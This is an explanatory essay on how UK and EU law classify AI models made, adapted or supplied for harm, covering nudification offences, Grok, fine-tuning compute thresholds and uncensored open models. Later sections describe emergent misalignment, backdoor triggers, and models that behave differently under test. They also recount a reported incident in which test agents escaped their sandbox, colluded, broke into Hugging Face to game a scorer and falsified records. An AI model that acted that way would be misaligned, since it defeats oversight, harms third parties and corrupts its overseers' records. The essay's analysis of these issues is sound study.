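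The essay's title is still too broad. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some protective measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its use, so a blanket rule in either direction is unhelpful. Data filtering, for example, has to be done at the model level because nobody can add it after training.

A stronger objection is that some models raise the risk in almost any setting. Petrol is a worse fire hazard than milk nearly everywhere, even though the danger from a can of petrol depends on where it is put. Similarly, one model can be ranked above another if it does better in every scaffold. In the medical study's browser tasks, Qwen3.6 completed 32% even in its worst scaffold, while neither Gemma 4 nor gpt-oss-120b exceeded 26% in its best. An evaluator could therefore say that Qwen3.6 was the most capable of the three without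 knowing which scaffold a user had in mind. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b were closer, and their order depended on the scaffold.

Mythos 5 looks more like the petrol. It could beat specialised protein models on viral shells by reasoning alone, and it used design software skilfully when it had access to it. Harm also requires a user with bad intentions, materials and weak defences, so Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that capability is still not the same as harm. But a developer about to release a model to millions of people knows that some of them will have bad intentions and that some targets will have weak defences. This makes the context predictable enough for the model's capability to count as a risk in its own right.

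In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call the two kinds of assessment downstream and upstream. Downstream safety concerns a system in its place of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. Upstream safety concerns what a model could do beyond any one application. An upstream assessment has to assume something about tools, and assuming none would badly underestimate a model like gpt-oss-120b, which went from 0 to 26% with a change of scaffold. Davidson and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers test for dangerous capabilities with the best additions available, and apply protections at a lower level of capability than the one that worries them, because someone will probably build a better scaffold after release.

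## How do AI laws separate models made, adapted or merely usable for harm?

Testing a model with the best available tools can show what it is able to do, but lawmakers still have to decide who is responsible for that ability. Officials in Britain and the European Union have tried two main kinds of criteria: the purpose for which someone made, altered or supplied a model, and the amount of computing power used to alter it.

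### "Made or adapted" applied to software

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* takes the words "made or adapted" from the 1953 law on offensive weapons and applies them to software. Section 72 makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

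Programs and electronic information count as things, and so do services, as the government clarified in March 2026. In the House of Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones welcomed the change because much of modern AI is a cloud service rather than a program on a hard drive. A definition limited to files might not have covered a seller who keeps an altered model on a server and charges for access.

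The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes the practice the government had in mind. Offenders train an ordinary image model further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to remove it, found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Making or possessing the images was already a crime, but the altered models were not illegal. These models are the closest AI counterpart so far to the bat with a nail through it, because someone has altered an ordinary thing to make it better at causing harm, and the training material leaves little doubt about why.

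Section 72 leaves out the 1953 Act's third category, the ordinary article that somebody carries with intent to injure. Someone who plans to misuse an unaltered image model on their laptop therefore does not possess a prohibited generator. If they make an abuse image, the older law on indecent images applies, much as the law of assault applied to the carpenter who used his hammer at Blackfriars.

In other respects the new offence is stricter than the old one, because it covers possession at home as well as in public and has no general defence of reasonable excuse. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the thing was. Someone accused only of possession also has a defence if they prove that another person sent it unasked and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Not knowing is a more plausible defence for software than for weapons,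 since nails in a chair leg are visible but inspecting a file of weights doesn't show what the model was trained on. A separate provision protects internet companies that store a generator for a user without knowing what it is, as long as they remove it promptly once they find out.

The law is less clear about someone who only removes safeguards. Suppose a hobbyist strips the filters from an image model to make lawful adult pictures, which probably also makes illegal images easier to produce. English judges had similar trouble with the pickaxe handle and the pool cue, which were also altered by taking something away. The words "for use for creating" suggest that the purpose of the alteration matters. So does the factsheet, which describes the target as offenders who optimise models specifically for this material and says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". On that reading, the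 hobbyist has committed no offence under section 72, even if the model is as dangerous as one stripped to produce illegal images.

The only conclusive proof that a model can produce a child abuse image is the image itself, so developers who tested their own safeguards could have committed a crime. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced powers to authorise AI developers and child protection charities to carry out such tests. The 2026 Act includes a power to let approved organisations possess generators for this purpose.

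In late August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72 as prospective, meaning that it had not yet come into force.

### A reasonable person and all reasonable steps

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026, criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing "for use as" a generator of fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years. Unlike section 72, section 99 does not criminalise possession.

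To establish purpose, the prosecution needs to show only that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier made or supplied the thing for this use. It does not have to prove what the supplier privately intended, so someone who advertises an app for undressing people in photographs could not escape liability by claiming to have built it for fashion designers.

This test resembles the way juries decide what a butterfly knife is made for, but it gives more weight to the particular supplier's conduct. Section 99 would apply to someone who sells an ordinary model as a generator of fake intimate images, because selling it that way is supplying it for that use. The seller is like a shopkeeper who relabels ordinary hammers as weapons. The new label alone would not make the model's original developer guilty.

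The definition of a generator does not mention consent, so it covers a tool that performers use to create images of themselves as well as an app for humiliating classmates. Consent matters only for a defence, which requires the accused to prove that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the generator to create images of somebody without that person's consent.

The defence makes safeguards part of the legal question, whereas a lockable sheath has no bearing on whether a dagger is an offensive weapon. Under section 99, two companies could supply identical weights for the same purpose, and only the company that checked whether the people in the pictures had agreed would have a defence. To decide the case, a court would have to look beyond the model to the filters, the identity checks and the company's response to complaints, which are all parts of the object on the service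 reading.

The defence is also demanding, because a company has to show that it took all reasonable steps. Neglecting one simple, obvious precaution could be enough to convict it. What is reasonable will presumably change as safeguards improve. The defence is harder for someone who publishes weights, because downloaders can leave out any filter and the publisher cannot check anybody's consent. Such a publisher would have to rely mainly on steps taken before release, such as filtering the training data. A court might have to decide whether keeping the weights private was itself a reasonable step.

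Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) notes that both offences apply to companies as well as individuals. A director who consents to or connives in the company's offence is also personally guilty.

### Grok's image editing

The best-known recent case involved a general-purpose tool and arose before either section was law. In December 2025 Elon Musk announced an image-editing feature for Grok, the chatbot that his company xAI offers on the social network X. Users used it to turn photographs of real people into sexualised pictures. TheyWorkForYou's *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026) includes a letter to the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, which cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok generated three million such pictures. The letter adds that thousands appeared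 to show children.

X put the feature behind a paywall, and further restrictions followed in mid-January. Grok still produced such images afterwards, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). In March, Baltimore sued xAI and an Amsterdam court ruled against the company. A British member of Parliament later brought her own claim. Kendall called the deepfakes "weapons of abuse", applying the term to the pictures rather than the software that made them.

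In the terms used for physical objects, Grok was an improvised weapon, because its users had not altered it and most people use it for other things. However, xAI chose to supply the editing feature and decided which safeguards to put around it, while a hammer's maker has no similar control over whom the hammer can hit.

At first, ministers said their planned ban on "nudification" tools would not cover such products. Kendall wrote that it would apply only to apps made solely to create fake nude images without consent. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, warned that this might leave out Grok, according to MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026). On 14 January, Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told the Lords that the offence would exclude general-purpose tools "not designed solely or principally to generate non-consensual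 images".

The Conservative peer Baroness Shawcross-Wolfson had just pointed out that developers could get round such a rule by adding a second function to an undressing app and calling it multi-purpose (Parallel Parliament, *Social Media*, 2026). English weapons law already addresses this problem, because the Court of Appeal held that a flick knife is still a weapon when it doubles as a lighter. But that reasoning works only when a thing's harmful purpose is plain, so it would not help with Grok, whose other functions are genuine.

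The government then published different wording. In February, Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the offence would capture "all intimate image generators (apps, websites, AI models, bots and more)". The enacted definition of the offence contains neither "solely" nor "principally". Baroness Lloyd spoke before the government had put its plan into these words, so her statement is a poor guide to what they mean.

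Whether section 99 now covers a product like Grok probably depends on what a court treats as the thing supplied. Few people would say that xAI supplies the whole chatbot for use as a generator of intimate images. But a service counts as a thing, so a prosecutor could argue that the image editor is a thing in its own right. The court can consider all the circumstances, which might include the company's advertising and its decision to keep offering a feature after learning how people used it. The prosecutor's reading seems better for a feature that the company knows people use this way on a large scale, but the wording does not require it.

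If courts take the narrower view, safeguards matter only after the prosecution has shown that someone supplied the product as a generator. Oddly, the maker of a general-purpose product with no safeguards would not need the defence, while the maker of a specialised app with fairly good ones would have to prove that it had taken every reasonable step.

Section 72 fits Grok even less well, because nobody made or adapted it to create child abuse images. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, objected to this gap. Her amendment would have required providers of generative AI to assess the risk of people using their services to create such images, and to agree on steps to reduce any risk they found within 14 days. Without such a duty, she argued, the government had made a key offence too narrow to cover most service providers. Lord Russell,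 who supported her, called the models designed mainly for abuse "the tip of the iceberg". At an earlier stage, a minister had called the burden of such amendments unmanageable and unnecessary, and section 72 as enacted contains no such duty.

Kidron also said that a model's failure to protect children is a design choice and not an accident. That is a better argument for holding developers responsible than for calling the model "made" for abuse, and it is close to Forge's view that scientists answer for what they should have foreseen. A company that leaves out a safeguard has made its product carelessly. The natural remedy is to require the safeguard, and the European Union chose something close to that in 2026.

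### The EU ban

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a short list of practices. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added to that list systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. These additions apply from 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026).

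The Commission had not proposed these bans. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a version in March, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* traces the pressure for a ban to the Grok controversy.

The Next Web also says that the ban covers tools whose "primary purpose" is to create such images, but the adopted text goes further. Under the wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the regulation, a provider may not put a system on the market in either of two situations:

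- Generating the material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Under a third rule, deployers, the businesses and other organisations that use a system, break the law only if they use it in order to generate the material. This covers a deployer who gets past the safeguards of a lawful system, but not one who produces such an image by accident. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use, so private individuals who create the images are subject to national criminal law instead.

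The table compares these rules with the two British offences.

| Rule | What brings a tool or its user within the rule | How safeguards count | An ordinary general-purpose tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK section 72 | Somebody made or adapted the tool for creating child abuse images | They are not part of the test | Probably outside |
| UK section 99 | A reasonable person would think somebody made, adapted or supplied it to generate fake intimate images | The accused may prove that they took all reasonable steps | Unclear |
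| EU, intended purpose | The provider means the tool to generate the banned material | Measures to collect and demonstrate consent matter for images of adults | Outside |
| EU, foreseeable outcome | The tool can foreseeably and repeatedly generate the material without significant modification | The rule applies only if safeguards are inadequate | Inside, if safeguards are inadequate |
| EU, use | A deployer uses the tool for that purpose | Getting past them is no excuse | The user is covered, whatever the tool was made for |

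The British offences have no counterpart to the rule on foreseeable outcomes, which allows a regulator to act against a general-purpose product without showing that anybody made, altered or advertised it for harm. Grok's image editor, as it worked in early January, would very likely have failed this test for at least some of its output. But the EU ban does not cover all the images that caused the outcry over Grok. It applies only to images that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity, so it excludes an edit that puts a woman in a bikini.

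The phrase "without requiring significant technical modification" is a test of ready conversion. Under the EU rule, as under the American rule on starter guns, a safeguard counts for little if users can defeat it without much technical work. A jailbreak does not modify the system, and the regulation's preamble says providers should allow for reasonably foreseeable ways around their safeguards. Those safeguards can be imperfect if they match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. The preamble's examples include cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and detecting abuse.

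It is hard to decide which modifications are significant. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but it can take very little work. In experiments on hidden skills, a single training example was sometimes enough to bring one out. Leaving a separate filter out of an open-weight system takes even less work. The article sets no threshold in hours, money or training examples, so providers of open models could object that it is vague, much as challengers have objected to the American gun-kit rule. Under the preamble, corrective measures should take account of how a system was released, including as open source, but it does not specify how much conversion work is enough to make the next person responsible.

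The preamble also says that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. The EU therefore left the capability lawful and regulated how companies supply it.

### A third of the original compute

The European Commission set a numerical threshold for when someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model also becomes a provider under the EU's AI Act. It needed a rule because anyone can fine-tune such a model. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must also assess and reduce serious risks.

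Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute (the total number of arithmetic operations) that went into training the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

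A common rule of thumb makes it easy to see where the line falls. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights:

compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and somebody then fine-tunes all of its weights on 300 million more tokens.

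| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁶) | 1.26 × 10²⁰ |

The fine-tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of about 17,000. Both runs use the same number of weights, so they can be compared by token count alone, and the modifier would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

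O'Brien and colleagues further trained their filtered models on up to 300 million tokens, a nontrivial amount, and this was enough to recover part of the missing biology knowledge. Even a developer's own post-training may fall below the threshold. If the chip time for Olmo 3 is a fair guide, an outsider who repeated all of its post-training would use only about a fifth of the original compute.

The Commission set the threshold so high because it did not think every modification should make somebody a provider. A lower threshold would impose the paperwork on many small companies and hobbyists. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in a single number, which a company can estimate before it starts work. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability but considers it the most suitable one for now. It recognised that few current modifications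 would reach the threshold, and expected the number to grow.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission can revise them without new legislation. Cuatrecasas lists the main changes in the 2026 Omnibus, and none of them concerns when a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider.

One objection is that compute does not track hazard. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that regulators like compute and model size because they are easy to define and measure, but that rules based on them cover some harmless systems and miss some harmful ones. The one-third threshold has both faults. A company that trained a model on 5 trillion tokens of harmless text, such as novels and newspapers, would become a provider, while someone who trained the same model to produce abuse images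 would use far too little compute to count as one.

Technical rules also encourage people to change their technique without changing the result. Wang, Selbst and colleagues give the example of EU rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory method. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, although the resulting crops may be no safer. A company that wanted to avoid the duties of a provider could similarly keep its training just below the one-third threshold.

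The threshold makes more sense as a rule about documentation than as a rule about danger. It leaves most duties with the original developer, which is reasonable when fine-tuning only uncovers what the model could already do. It works less well when a small, specialised dataset teaches the model something new, because compute measures the amount of training, not what the model learned. Donoway and colleagues' count of the bits that training adds would be a more relevant measure, but a small company could hardly be expected to calculate it before deciding whether the law applied.

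Wang, Selbst and colleagues would allow technical proxies only as a last resort. They require that rules about uses and consequences be demonstrably impractical, that the risk be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and that the proxy's benefits outweigh its harms. The Commission can fairly argue that such rules are impractical, since nobody could test the capabilities of every fine-tuned model on the internet. Its case on severity is weaker, because the same fraction applies to a customer-service model and to one retrained on virology.

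EU law does use a purpose test for finished systems. Wang, Selbst and colleagues point out that a deployer who substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, can become its provider. Someone could therefore take on a provider's duties for a high-risk system without training the model further. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider is then no longer responsible as provider of that particular system, but must give the new provider documentation and technical help. It can avoid this duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

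### Regulating by intended use and foreseeable effect

Gupta and Reddie want to replace compute as the main measure of danger. They make much the same objection to American policy, which set thresholds for training whole models rather than modifying them. They note that the Ukrainian military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, running on modest hardware. No threshold meant for the largest models would cover these systems.

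Gupta and Reddie propose that governments regulate AI systems according to "their intended use and foreseeable effects". The idea comes from the law of armed conflict, under which states must review a new weapon or method of warfare before adopting it. Reviewers consider how the weapon will be used and what it will do, as well as what it is made of. Gupta and Reddie think this approach suits software, which has no physical form worth regulating.

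In practice they would rely on tests of dangerous tasks. Each test would specify its data, its measure of success, the conditions of use and the hardware. A chemical weapons test, for example, would measure whether a system could design a new toxic molecule, because describing a known nerve agent is weak evidence of dangerous capability. Anyone who wanted to deploy or export an advanced capability would have to show that it did not materially increase risk. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would design the tests, and a secure public computing facility would run them. Regulators could keep compute thresholds, but would update them based on the test results.

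Intention is the weakest part of the proposal. Gupta and Reddie concede that it is difficult to prove and that proving it does not prevent harm, so their definition also covers any system with an immediate capability to cause serious harm. This second criterion is so broad that it may make intention largely irrelevant. A system that can find and exploit unknown software flaws counts as weaponized whatever its developer intended, so Mythos 5 would qualify even though Anthropic supplies it to defenders. The reasonable-person test in section 99 is a more modest solution, because it lets a court infer purpose from how someone makes and supplies a product without treating capability as proof.

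Foreseeability is also difficult to apply to a tool with thousands of uses. Wang, Selbst and colleagues explain that courts generally limit liability to foreseeable harm and have been reluctant to hold the makers of general-purpose products responsible for crimes committed with them. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. AI developers can foresee broad kinds of misuse, such as fraud, but seldom a particular fraud. Sometimes they have clearer warning. Kidron told the Lords that people had reported the risk with Grok as early as July 2025, months before the editing feature launched. The EU rule narrows the problem by requiring the outcome to be reproducible as well as foreseeable, and by accepting adequate safeguards as sufficient.

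Gupta and Reddie also acknowledge that developers could train their systems to do well on the tests, that the choice of what to test is a contested political judgment, and that a central testing office could become a bottleneck that favours companies with good access to it. Their demand that developers show their systems add no risk raises a further problem, because failing to elicit a capability is only weak evidence that a system lacks it.

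Secrecy may be the hardest of these problems. Gupta and Reddie want officials to explain how they construct the tests and to withhold only what security requires. But a detailed test for designing nerve agents would help someone trying to make one, so officials would have to withhold a good deal. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how this can go wrong, because officials justified it with an evaluation they never published. A company that cannot see the test cannot know before release whether its model will pass, but it can easily calculate a third of the original compute.

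## Which features of AI models have no counterpart in physical objects?

The new British offences take some of their wording from a law about objects such as knives and chair legs. Each of these is a single object, usually shows where somebody has altered it, and does nothing until a person picks it up. AI models differ on all three points. Training can also change a model in ways the trainer didn't plan, a problem that doesn't arise when someone drives nails through a bat.

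### One alteration, many copies

An open-weight model needs altering only once, because everyone else can download the result. Bats have to be spiked one at a time, so the labour limits how many spiked bats there are.

Researchers have counted altered models in several ways. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), searched Hugging Face for language models that somebody had deliberately altered so they would stop refusing requests, and for repackaged copies of them, many compressed to run on ordinary computers. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched the same site by keyword and totalled the downloads. In tests, 20 of the altered models complied with about 80% of unsafe requests, compared with about 19% for unaltered models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition that includes models that never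 had safeguards. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) counted versions of image models adapted to depict particular people, 96% of them women.

| Study | What it counted | Number | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Language models with refusals removed, January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | Not reported |
| Sokhansanj | Pages offering altered language models, to September 2025 | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
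| Lin and colleagues | Language models without safeguards, altered or not | 11,598 | Over 1 million each for 25 models |
| Hawkins | Image models adapted to depict particular people | Almost 35,000 | Almost 15 million since November 2022 |

The download figures are easy to misread, partly because one person may download the same model several times. Sokhansanj's figure of 43.1 million is only slightly more than the 38.4 million downloads of a single popular unaltered model. The most downloaded model in Lin and colleagues' count, with over 19 million downloads, is an unaltered base model that had no refusals to remove, so their total overstates how much alteration has taken place.

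Altering models has also become easier. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original altered models a month before a tool automated the process in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one technique, up from about 600 in 2024.

Copying weakens the test of ready conversion the most, because somebody who downloads an altered copy has nothing left to convert. The "made or adapted" test is less affected. A chair leg studded with nails is an adapted weapon whoever is holding it, and a copy of an altered model could likewise count as adapted whoever has downloaded it.

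Even so, copying makes it harder to say whose purpose counts. One person may remove a model's refusals on principle, another may compress it, and a third may use it for fraud. Only 24% of the people who altered models in the 10a Labs study also repackaged them. The company found 1,643 applications that used such models and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, though it relied on an AI classifier that nobody checked against human judgments. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told NPR that criminals use models simply because models are tools, and he objected to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. If that objection is his real motive, he hasn't adapted anything to cause harm, but the fraudster still benefits from his work.

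Taking down the original does little good once copies exist. One account responsible for 936 repackaged models has disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies are still circulating. Enforcement might work better against the accounts that do the most repackaging, since three of them produced 52% of the copies.

Designs for printed guns spread in much the same way. In 2013 people downloaded Defense Distributed's plans for a plastic pistol about 100,000 times in two days, before the US State Department had the company remove them. But each of those people still needed a printer, ammunition and some hours of work to make a usable weapon, whereas an altered model is usable as soon as it is running.

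The comparison with printed guns works better for the largest open models, which need expensive hardware to run, but most of the copying involves smaller models. In the 10a Labs study, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights, few enough for a good laptop to run. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues found that removing safeguards increases a model's dangerous capabilities less when the model is smaller, so the altered models that circulate most widely are probably not the most dangerous.

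### Training that spills over

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Driving a nail through a bat, by contrast, makes the bat better at injuring people and has no effect on anything else.

Jan Betley and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no misaligned answers.

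Later experiments have produced the effect with other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight Llama model on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity towards honesty as it answered. This raised the honesty score above its original level, but the misaligned rate fell only to between 20.8% and 24.2%. These rates can't be compared directly with Betley and colleagues' 20%, because the models and training data were different.

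Spillover is a problem for the makeshift class, which assumes that an alteration fairly closely matches the harm it makes easier. Someone who trains a model to give reckless investment advice may not know that it will also give bad answers on other subjects. Ormerod and Laird would ask what the person who made the alteration intended, but that intention covers only part of the result. Accidental loss of refusals is a simpler case because the model only stops declining requests, whereas a misaligned model may give a harmful answer to a harmless question.

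In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The broad misalignment almost disappeared. The purpose implied by the training data changed how the model itself behaved, whereas in weapons law the purpose of an alteration affects how a court classifies the object.

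The best reply is that spillover changes a model's tendencies rather than its abilities. GPT-4o could presumably have written a speech in favour of enslaving humans before anyone fine-tuned it. There is also some evidence that the bad behaviour partly reflects what was in the model before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

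This reply successfully defends the distinction as a way of sorting capabilities, but it also shows how much the distinction leaves out. A hammer does nothing when left alone, whereas a model can act without supervision, so its tendencies can matter as much as its abilities.

### Hazards that nobody can see

A jury can see that an edge has been sharpened or a bottle broken, but it cannot tell what a model will do by looking at the file of weights. The only reliable way to find out is to test the model, which takes time.

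Lin and colleagues could not practically test every model when they looked for ones without safeguards. Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 language models in June 2024, and each took at least ten minutes to install, so installing them one after another would have taken more than 13 years before any testing. The team instead inferred most of its results from the models' descriptions and from which models they were derived from, then tested a random sample of 84, all of which did lack safeguards. 10a Labs and Sokhansanj also searched mainly for names and labels. All three counts could easily miss an altered model with an innocent description.

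Testing can also miss hazards. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy report on open-weight models, warns that standard evaluations often fail to show when fine-tuning has accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. A hazard may also appear only under particular conditions. Betley and colleagues trained one version of their model to give misaligned answers when a trigger was present, and it seemed normal otherwise. A tester who didn't know about the trigger would probably have passed the model.

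Unlike a blank-firing pistol in a police laboratory, an AI model can also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. If a model behaves better when it appears to be under examination, a good test result is weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers.

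Physical hazards can also be hidden. Those pistols looked harmless until the police converted some, and nobody can tell by looking that a white powder is poisonous. Physical products can even be designed to recognise tests. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution during it. Regulators responded by measuring emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. The equivalent for AI would be to monitor models in use, which is possible for a closed model but not for an open one running on somebody's laptop.

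Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software that recognised emissions tests, so there was code to find and someone to blame. An AI model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. Tendencies are harder to uncover than capabilities. One demonstration was enough to recover the hidden skills in the AI Security Institute's contest, but no comparably simple procedure reveals how a model will behave once it no longer appears to be under test.

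### An attack that nobody ordered

The hardest case for the weapon comparison occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Some of the agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, notes that the models had been told to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own tests.

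OpenAI let outside investigators read about 1,300 agent records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers switched off for the test.

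Many agents had been given tasks that they could not solve in the required way, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of METR's findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face's own investigation had concluded that the intruders wanted the test answers. METR's account is probably more reliable on this point, because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning and many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But METR relied on AI models to analyse most of the material, and warns that they may have described the agents too charitably.

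The agents had been instructed to use only one specified vulnerability. In their reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but went ahead because it would help the shared effort to cheat. Some also tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records it examined. In the cases it saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but investigators who rely on such records still have reason to worry.

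If the holder's intention determines whether something is a weapon, OpenAI's model was presumably not a weapon even while it was breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI intended its agents to attack test programs, and nobody has shown that any employee wanted them to attack Hugging Face. Under the approach of the Chemical Weapons Convention, security research would presumably count as a permitted purpose. If the intention is instead attributed to the agents, since they planned for days and wrote down their reasons, then the model is both the weapon and its holder. The test then no longer separates the two, and no court could convict the model.

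The best reply comes from the law on animals, which can do harm without anyone directing them. Under Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, an owner can be guilty of an offence if a dog is dangerously out of control, even if the owner never wanted it to hurt anyone. Liability depends on who was responsible for controlling the dog. This approach seems to fit the July incident much better than the law on cricket bats does, although the comparison is imperfect because an AI model can recruit several hundred others over a message board and a dog cannot.

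California took a similar approach on 16 November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state is relying on its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The case concerns how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public about them, so the state doesn't have to show that anyone intended the attack or that the model was a weapon.

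Whether the attack was foreseeable depends partly on how specific the prediction had to be. Hardly anyone would have predicted that 700 agents would cooperate against that particular company, but the general danger was easier to anticipate. According to METR, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that one first gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June, nearly two weeks before the test began. Much will depend on whether staff noticed these events at the time. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed the warning signs, and that it has since admitted losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times. Xinhua reports a further allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

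OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This is a weak answer to the charge of foreseeability, because OpenAI could have been expected to plan for a danger that the whole industry has identified. It may still be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue.
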